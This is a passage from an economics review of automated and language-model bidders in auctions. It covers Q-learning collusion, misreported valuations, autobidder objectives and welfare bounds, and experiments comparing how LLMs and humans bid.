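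Suppose both programs bid 0.30, then one tries 0.35 and wins every time. The other starts losing, tries new bids and eventually settles on 0.35 too. Each now wins half the auctions at a higher price than before. But the score for 0.30 still reflects when both were bidding 0.30, so it looks better than the score for 0.35, and the bids drift back down. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price, so winning bids don't drift down this way.

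The effect disappears if the programs are given the lowest bid that would have won, because they can then calculate what every other bid would have earned. A program that bid 0.35 calculates that 0.30 would have lost, and lowers the score it gives to 0.30. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price.

Bichler and colleagues cite these simulations when they offer their exponent game as a reason why automated bidders might bid below equilibrium. But the simulated bids are low because of how the programs update their scores, not because of what they are trying to maximise. When both bidders always value the item at 1, competition should push the price close to 1 even if the programs have exponents of 1.25.

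Researchers disagree about how much the simulations reveal about real markets. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) attributes the low first-price revenue to specific implementations of Q-learning in which both bidders use the same method. According to *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the main systems on large auction platforms instead solve the problem of how to spread a budget over many auctions. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) found little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices, and cites work in which programs that experiment enough do not collude.

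The word "collusion" is contested. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites Jason Hartline's argument that some prices above the competitive level come from firms that each behave uncompetitively without coordinating.

These objections weaken the prediction that first-price advertising auctions will earn a quarter of what they should, but they don't show that other learning methods are safe. No-regret programs can also pool at low bids in first-price auctions, and Ahunbay and Bichler note that the condition they need to rule this out fails even when valuations are normally distributed.

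### What owners tell a program that learns

A learning program adjusts to its rival's actual bids, so it can respond to the rival's settings without seeing them, which removes the main weakness of the exponent game. Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, models two owners who choose how often their Q-learning programs experiment. The programs then play the same game forever, and each owner receives its program's long-run average profit. The theory covers a family of games that resemble the prisoner's dilemma, including a first-price auction between two bidders with the same constant valuation.

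Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium without randomised choices, both owners earn more than in the equilibrium of a single auction. The proof uses a program that never experiments. If its rival does experiment, a long enough run of competitive bids from the rival moves the program to the competitive bid permanently. The program then profits whenever the rival tries a lower bid. An owner can therefore always secure more than the competitive profit by choosing such a program, so no equilibrium can give an owner less. If neither program experiments, they may start at low bids and stay there.

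In simulated price competition, Conjeaud also finds that owners set their programs to experiment more than would maximise their joint profit, because a program that experiments more can exploit a cooperative rival for a while. Letting owners choose how much their programs experiment therefore reduces collusion but doesn't remove it.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, ask whether owners should report their true valuations to their bidding programs. The programs use multiplicative weights, an algorithm that raises the probability of bids that would have done well in past auctions. Each owner's valuation stays the same in every auction.

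In the second-price auction, an owner can gain by misreporting a valuation to the bidding program. If the reported valuations are 1 and 0.5, the first program always wins in the long run but pays only about 0.27 on average. The losing program earns nothing from any bid below the winning one, so it has no reason to settle at 0.5 and keeps using lower bids as well. An owner with a true valuation of 0.4 would always lose to a rival with 0.5 if both reported truthfully, but by reporting 1 that owner always wins and pays less than 0.4 on average.

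In the first-price auction, the owners do best to report their valuations truthfully, provided the programs' bids settle down. The program with the higher reported valuation then wins and pays about the other's reported valuation, as in a textbook second-price auction, so an owner's report affects whether they win but not what they pay. In the exponent game, by contrast, valuations change from auction to auction, and a softer setting lowers the bids that the owner has to beat.

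The result also depends on selling a single item. In a first-price auction of two advertising slots, the second worth half as much as the first, Kolumbus and Nisan find that one owner exaggerates its value as much as possible and the other understates its value somewhat. The seller then receives 11 per cent of the total value, compared with 33 per cent in the Nash equilibrium. A companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), extends the analysis to games in general. An action that is always worse than another when a player acts directly may still be worth choosing when a learning program plays for them.

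### Objectives that advertisers actually set

Advertisers often tell their bidding software to get as many clicks or sales as possible while keeping an acceptable return on spending. They rarely give it a risk exponent. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that such automated bidders, or autobidders, handle more than 80 per cent of online advertising traffic.

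Jiang and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee of Anonymous Pricing for Mixed Bidders*, describe the possible objectives with one formula. A bidder maximises the average of

value won − θ × payment,

where θ measures how much the bidder minds paying. A profit maximiser has θ = 1 and a value maximiser has θ = 0. Hybrid bidders lie in between. Anyone with θ below 1 must also meet a return target T,

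average value won ≥ T × average payment,

with T at least 1.

The target applies to all purchases together, so a value maximiser will knowingly overpay for some items. Suppose valuations are uniform between 0 and 100 and the seller asks a fixed price of 60. A profit maximiser buys when their valuation is at least 60. A value maximiser with T = 1 buys when their valuation is at least 20, because the average value of those purchases is 60. Gains on the items valued above 60 offset losses on those valued below it, so the buyer makes no profit overall. With T = 1.25, the average has to be 75, so the buyer buys only when their valuation is at least 50.

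No risk exponent can produce this behaviour, because a bidder with CRRA utility judges each auction separately and never pays 60 for an item worth 20.

Value maximisers also have a reason to bid above their valuations in second-price auctions. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) describes an autobidder that multiplies all its valuations by the largest single number that meets its target return. If the highest rival bid is uniform between 0 and 100, bidding truthfully wins an average value of 33.3 per auction for a payment of 16.7, a return of 2. An autobidder with a target of 1.5 multiplies its valuations by 1.58. This raises the average value won to 43.3 but lowers profit from 16.7 to 14.4. An analyst who treated these bids as valuations would overstate the valuations by 58 per cent.

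The argument that the second-price auction works whatever bidders believe about each other therefore doesn't apply to these bidders. They have no dominant bid, because the right multiplier depends on the prices they pay elsewhere. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) points out that the same reported targets can also lead to several equilibria, so it is unclear what it means for an advertiser to gain by misreporting a target.

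### Markets with both kinds of bidder

A value maximiser that gets one item for less than its value can take another from a bidder who values it far more. Suppose advertiser A values one item at 100 and a second at 1, while advertiser B values only the second, at 100. In separate second-price auctions, A gets the first item for nothing. A can then outbid B for the second item and pay 100, since the two items together are worth 101 to A. B can't win without losing money. The total value is 101, but it would have been 200 if B had won the second item.

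A 2019 proof cited in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) shows that value maximisers in second-price auctions always achieve at least half of the optimal liquid welfare, so this example is nearly the worst possible. Liquid welfare counts what advertisers would be willing to pay for the items they win. In *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping*, Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the same bound for online shops where one seller can win several advertising slots on the same page, and also prove that an equilibrium always exists there.

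For first-price auctions, the guarantee depends on who is bidding. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues derive or extend the following bounds for bidders in many simultaneous auctions.

| Bidders | Share of optimal liquid welfare guaranteed |
|---|---|
| Profit maximisers only | 63% |
| Value maximisers only | 50% |
| Both | 46% |

The mixed market has the weakest guarantee of the three, so averaging the results for the two symmetric markets would be too optimistic. The difference is small, though, and the guarantee stays at 50 per cent if no bidder has θ above 0.79. These guarantees are for worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. The bounds cover average play by no-regret programs as well as Nash equilibrium, so they are more relevant to software than most equilibrium results. Good reserve prices improve the bounds. In a market of only profit maximisers or only value maximisers,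 the guarantee approaches 100 per cent as the reserve approaches the most the seller could charge.

Revenue is harder to predict when the seller doesn't know what each bidder is maximising. Jiang and Skoulakis therefore study the simplest way to sell, a single posted price that anyone may accept. They show that a value maximiser buys exactly as often as a profit maximiser with some other distribution of valuations. In the earlier example with T = 1, the value maximiser whose valuations run from 0 to 100 behaves like a profit maximiser whose valuations run from 50 to 100. Someone who sees only which prices a buyer accepts can't tell the two apart, just as someone who sees only first-price bids can't tell risk aversion from regret.

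The seller's best price is 50 for either buyer, but the profit maximiser accepts it half the time and the value maximiser always does, so the seller earns 25 on average from the first and 50 from the second. Using the equivalence, Jiang and Skoulakis prove that the best posted price earns at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the highest possible revenue for any mix of profit maximisers, value maximisers and hybrids. No general guarantee for posted prices can exceed about 38 per cent.

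They also find that competition can hurt the seller. Replacing a posted price with an auction that has the same reserve never lowers revenue when bidders maximise profit, but it can when they maximise value, even in a first-price auction. This is likely because a bidder who has to pay more for contested items must give up some of the overpriced purchases that its return target used to allow.

### Budgets as a commitment to bid less

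An advertiser who wants profit may still hand its bidding to a program that maximises value, because that is what the platform offers. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, study what instructions such advertisers should give. Each advertiser sets a budget, a maximum bid or both. The programs then spend up to those limits in first-price auctions, and the advertisers judge the result by their own preferences. The structure is the same as in the exponent game, but advertising platforms actually offer these settings.

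In one example, two advertisers compete for the same advertising space and set only their budgets. Their bidding programs spend the budgets in full, and each advertiser gets space in proportion to its budget. If one advertiser has a budget of 1, the other needs a budget of 9 to get 90 per cent of the space and 99 to get 99 per cent.

Suppose each advertiser values the whole supply at 100 and wants profit. With budgets B₁ and B₂, the first earns

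100B₁/(B₁ + B₂) − B₁.

Each owner does best with a budget of 25 if the other chooses 25. They split the space, pay 50 in total and make a profit of 25 each. If they had told their programs to bid up to 100, competition would have driven the total payment to 100 and left them no profit. A tight budget thus has the same effect as a risk-seeking exponent, and the rival doesn't have to see the budget, because the rival's program reacts to market prices.

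Feng and colleagues prove that when advertisers know each other's preferences, any equilibrium without randomised choices achieves at least half of the optimal liquid welfare. If advertisers randomise, or know only the distribution of each other's preferences, the guarantee falls to a quarter. These guarantees hold even when some advertisers want profit and others want value, and when their distaste for spending grows at different rates.

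The result depends on advertisers being able to set budgets. If they can set only a maximum bid, which in this model is equivalent to a return target, the share of the optimal welfare they achieve can shrink in proportion to the number of advertisers. A maximum bid limits the price of each click but not the total bill, so an advertiser who fears an unexpectedly large one has to bid low everywhere.

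## How language models bid

An owner who does not want to choose an exponent, a return target or a budget can describe the objective in words and let a language model bid. If every owner asks for the highest expected profit, the bidders all seem to share one risk-neutral objective, so the symmetric model should fit them better than it fits people. Some researchers also hope to use language models as cheap substitutes for human subjects, which would require the models to differ from one another as people do.

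### One instruction, five models

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, last revised September 2026) compares five language models with people in seven kinds of auction. In each auction, three copies of one model bid against each other, with instructions to maximise expected profit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models that answer without reasoning at length first. GPT-5-mini reasons at length before answering, and Llama-3-8B is much smaller than the others.

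They scored each model by

100 × (average distance between bid and benchmark) / (average benchmark bid).

The benchmark is the risk-neutral equilibrium bid in first-price auctions and the bidder's valuation in second-price and ascending auctions with private values. With three bidders and valuations uniform between 0 and 49, the first-price benchmark averages about 16.3, so a score of 27.6 means that bids differ from it by about 4.5 on average.

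Most of the human studies reported summary figures instead of individual bids, so Shah and colleagues had to reconstruct the human scores. For example, when a study reported that half its subjects bid their valuation and 40 per cent bid more, the researchers assumed a distribution for each group's bids, fitted it to the study's other figures and simulated bids from it.

| Auction | People (rebuilt) | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
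|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| First-price, private | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, related private | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Ascending, exits hidden | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price, private | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
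| Ascending, exits visible | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

A dash means the model produced at most eight usable bids. GPT-5-mini produced none in the ascending auctions because it stated the best strategy at the start and never went through the price steps. In the sealed auctions with private valuations, it bid almost exactly at equilibrium.

The other models' errors differ from people's in size and, for GPT-4o and Gemini, also in direction. In second-price auctions with independent private valuations, people who don't bid their valuation nearly always bid more. When GPT-4o bid more than 2 per cent away from its valuation, it bid too little 81 per cent of the time, and Gemini always did. Claude mostly overbid. In the first-price auction, all three models overbid, as people do.

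Shah and colleagues place more weight on how the formats rank by size of deviation. In eight of the ten pairs of private-value settings, the format with the larger deviation is the same for GPT-4o as for people. The same is true of Claude and Gemini in five of the six pairs for which they have enough bids. Llama's ranking is the opposite of the human one in the three settings where it can be compared, and GPT-5-mini's errors are too small to rank.

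Shah and colleagues describe formats with larger deviations as harder, but the score doesn't separate difficulty from preference. Three bidders who all have η = 0.5 and make no mistakes would score 20 in the first-price auction and zero in the second-price auction, so risk aversion alone could rank those two formats in the same order as the human scores. The score also doesn't reflect direction, so bidding 10 per cent too much counts the same as bidding 10 per cent too little. Because the first-price benchmark is lower, missing it by 2 adds about 12 to the score, compared with 8 in the second-price auction. Shah and colleagues accept that the reconstructed human scores are too rough for comparing sizes, and they use them only for order and direction.

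### Risk aversion or a rule of thumb

GPT-4o's bids in other auction formats suggest that its apparent risk aversion in first-price auctions has a different explanation. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, collected about 11,000 of the model's bids in first-, second- and third-price auctions, each with a short plan that it wrote before bidding.

| Format, three bidders | GPT-4o's average bid, share of valuation | Risk-neutral benchmark |
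|---|---|---|
| First-price | 82% | 67% |
| Second-price | 88% | 100% |
| Third-price | 88% | 200% |

The first-price figure corresponds to an exponent of about 0.44. But in the other two formats, no one who prefers more money to less should bid below their valuation, whatever their attitude to risk. In all three formats, 60 to 68 per cent of the plans were to bid below the valuation, typically to keep a profit margin. GPT-4o seems to apply one rule of thumb regardless of what the winner pays. Its stated objective is profit and its first-price bids imply a risk-averse utility function, but neither explains the error in its second-price bids.

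Language models may still have a risk attitude when their instructions leave the choice open. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between portfolios with different expected returns μ and standard deviations σ, both in per cent. They fitted the utility function

μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a larger β means more risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse, but the estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Suppose a safe portfolio returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10. To accept a standard deviation of 30 instead, the first model would need a return of about 7.6 per cent and the second about 17.2 per cent.

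Buchanan and Foster also separated each model's preferences from the randomness in its choices. A language model gives each possible answer a score and then picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely. If one portfolio is better by one unit of utility, Gemma 4 (31B) chooses it about 81 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 (8B) only 51 per cent. Llama's choices would therefore vary a lot between runs even if its preferences stayed the same.

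The fitted preferences depended on presentation, however. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) fitted CRRA to simulated lottery choices and found that models matched people less well in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the subjects' daily language. But in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), the ranking of five of the six models by risk attitude hardly changed across three tasks.

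None of these three studies tested bidding, and a model that follows an instruction to maximise expected profit should not act on its own risk attitude. However, Buchanan and Foster showed that an owner can choose a model's risk attitude through further training, after which Llama 3.1 (8B) made choices that closely matched a target β.

### Changing the interface and the risk instruction

Zhu and colleagues varied how they presented a second-price auction to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 (27B), again with three bidders and valuations from 0 to 49. In the sealed version, the models bid below their valuations on average, with gaps ranging from 0.5 for Claude to 5.3 for Gemma. In an ascending version, where the models only had to decide at each price whether to stay in, the gaps shrank to between 0.1 and 1.2.

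Adding a sentence or two of explanation to the prompt also brought bids closer to valuations. Across the four models, sealed bids missed the valuation by 3.20 on average, and by 1.95 when the prompt explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what they pay. Describing what happens after winning and after losing reduced the error to 1.29. Asking the models to predict their rivals' behaviour increased the error from 3.16 to 3.93. Valuations, payments and the profit objective stayed the same throughout, so an analyst who fitted a utility function under each wording would mistake the effects of wording for differences in preference.

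In another test, Zhu and colleagues told the models what risk attitude to adopt. In the risk-averse version, the bidder would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $10 or nothing, and in the risk-seeking version, $6. If the bidder considers these sure amounts as good as the toss, they correspond to exponents of about 0.76 and 1.36.

Neither the risk-averse nor the risk-seeking instruction should affect bids in a second-price auction. But the risk-averse instruction increased average underbidding from 2.67 to 4.71, and the risk-seeking one made Claude overbid by 8.40 on average, with smaller effects on the other models. The models seem to have treated caution as a reason to bid low. Risk aversion raises bids in a first-price auction, so running the same test there would show whether a model had adopted the utility function or only associated caution with small numbers.

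### The missing spread

Even a model that gets the average right may be a poor substitute for a group of people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested 11 language models on the tasks from nine published experiments on business decisions. One was Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok's experiment on regret and feedback, in which people bid less if they saw how far their winning bids had exceeded the second-highest bids.

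Five of the 11 models reproduced that effect: DeepSeek-V3, the largest Llama model and three Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01, which none of Long and Tong's four human replications would have met. Passing this test is weak evidence that a model resembles a human group. If the model's simulated subjects all bid nearly alike, even a small difference between conditions can be statistically significant, so the model can pass more easily than people do.

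Zhang and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of human and simulated bids, using the Wasserstein distance. For two equally large sets of bids, this is calculated by sorting each set from lowest to highest, pairing the bids in order and averaging the gaps. If half the people bid 40, half bid 80 and every simulated bidder bids 60, the averages match but the distance is 20. For the largest Llama model, differences in spread made up more than 70 per cent of the distance in four of the nine experiments. In the regret experiment, however, the average bid was further off than the spread. Asking this model to explain its reasoning before bidding often improved its average bids but did little to improve their spread.

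In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) tried harder to produce varied subjects. They created 40 simulated sellers from each of three models and gave each one the age, gender, race and field of study of a real participant. The sellers then set reserve prices in 60 second-price auctions.

| Seller | Average reserve | Standard deviation | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
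| People | 27.3 | 23.2 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |

The demographic details did not produce a spread close to the one among people. The models earned slightly more than people but did not set the best reserve price. For a risk-neutral seller, that price is about 42 or 63, depending on which of the experiment's two distributions the valuations come from.

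Low reserves could reflect risk aversion. Telling the models to be risk-averse hardly changed their reserves, while telling them to be risk-seeking raised the reserves, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the models are cautious by default. The reserves stayed close together within each condition, though, so a single risk instruction shifts them as a group without making them differ from one another.

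The most effective remedy was to show each simulated seller the first 30 decisions of a particular person and ask it to continue in the same way. This halved the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and human reserves, from 0.62 to 0.31, although people still varied more than the simulated sellers. This method requires data from the people the simulation was supposed to replace.

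### Newer models

Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, older than those now in use. Zhu and colleagues also compared four newer models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Under the standard description of the second-price auction, these models' bids differed from their valuations by an average of only 0.03, so they did bid alike as long as the wording stayed the same.

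The models stopped agreeing when the prompt described the same rules differently, replacing "second-highest bid" with a "price to win" set by the highest rival bid. The two GPT models still bid their valuations, but Gemini's average error rose to 2.2 and Claude Sonnet 5's to 8.7. In many of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, but the auction was second-price. An analyst who saw only the bids might think Claude Sonnet 5 had a different utility function from the GPT models.

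*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them newer, in a harder task. Each model played a seller told to maximise total profit. In every round it competed against three simple pricing programs, offering each of 24 customers a version of a product at a price, and each customer took the best offer. The models had to learn the customers' tastes from which offers won.

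Average profit ranged from $266 to $2,976, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 78 per cent of the auctions and made $1.83 per sale, while Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off won 68 per cent and made $2.22. The difference in margins may come from misjudging customers and rivals, since no model earned even a third of what a seller with perfect hindsight could have earned. If both models had been choosing the best possible prices, Gemini's smaller margins would suggest that it was more risk-averse.

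More reasoning also changed the model's errors. GPT-5.4 earned $266 without extended reasoning and $1,936 with a lot of it. The profit it missed by losing customers fell from $7,703 to $1,570, while the profit it missed by charging too little rose from $3,054 to $5,058. Ahmed and colleagues describe this as a change from losing sales to underpricing, but the model also won more than twice as often, so the average underpricing per sale fell.

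### Models from different developers in one auction

Neither Shah and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues let different language models bid against each other. Real auctions may well mix models, and the results for identical copies don't directly apply to them. For example, a first-price auction might have three bidders with valuations drawn uniformly between 0 and 49, where some bid two-thirds of their valuation, like GPT-5-mini, and others bid 82 per cent, GPT-4o's average.

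| | All bid 67% | One bids 82%, two bid 67% | All bid 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of a bidder at 67% | 4.1 | 3.3 | – |
| Profit of a bidder at 82% | – | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Seller's revenue | 24.5 | 26.7 | 30.1 |
| Auctions won by a lower valuation | None | 12.5% | None |

Revenue in the mixed auction is close to a weighted average of the other two columns, as the averaging principle suggests, but the share of auctions with the wrong winner is not. The bidders at 67 per cent, like those in the false-consensus example, would gain nothing from learning which model they face.

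Someone modelling such a market should vary the language model and its instructions separately, because the same risk instruction had very different effects on Claude and on the other models. They should also vary the wording of the rules and the amount of reasoning, since either can change bids by more than a plausible difference in risk aversion would. The information about rivals should vary too, because prompting models to think about their rivals made bids worse. The modeller should also vary which models bid against each other, and in what proportions.

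Adding more copies of one model is a poor way to represent more bidders. When Zhu and colleagues gave a model the same valuation and prompt more than once, about 40 per cent of its sealed-bid plans were word-for-word duplicates. A hundred copies therefore provide much less information than a hundred people, and the copies' errors don't cancel out.

Estimating a separate bid function for each combination of model and instructions is safer than assigning each one a risk exponent. Second-price auctions with known valuations are a useful check, because a bidder told to maximise profit should bid its valuation, and any other bid is an error. The modeller would have to repeat the estimates whenever a developer releases a new version. In Ahmed and colleagues' market, Claude Opus 4.7 earned half as much as Opus 4.6 at the same reasoning setting.
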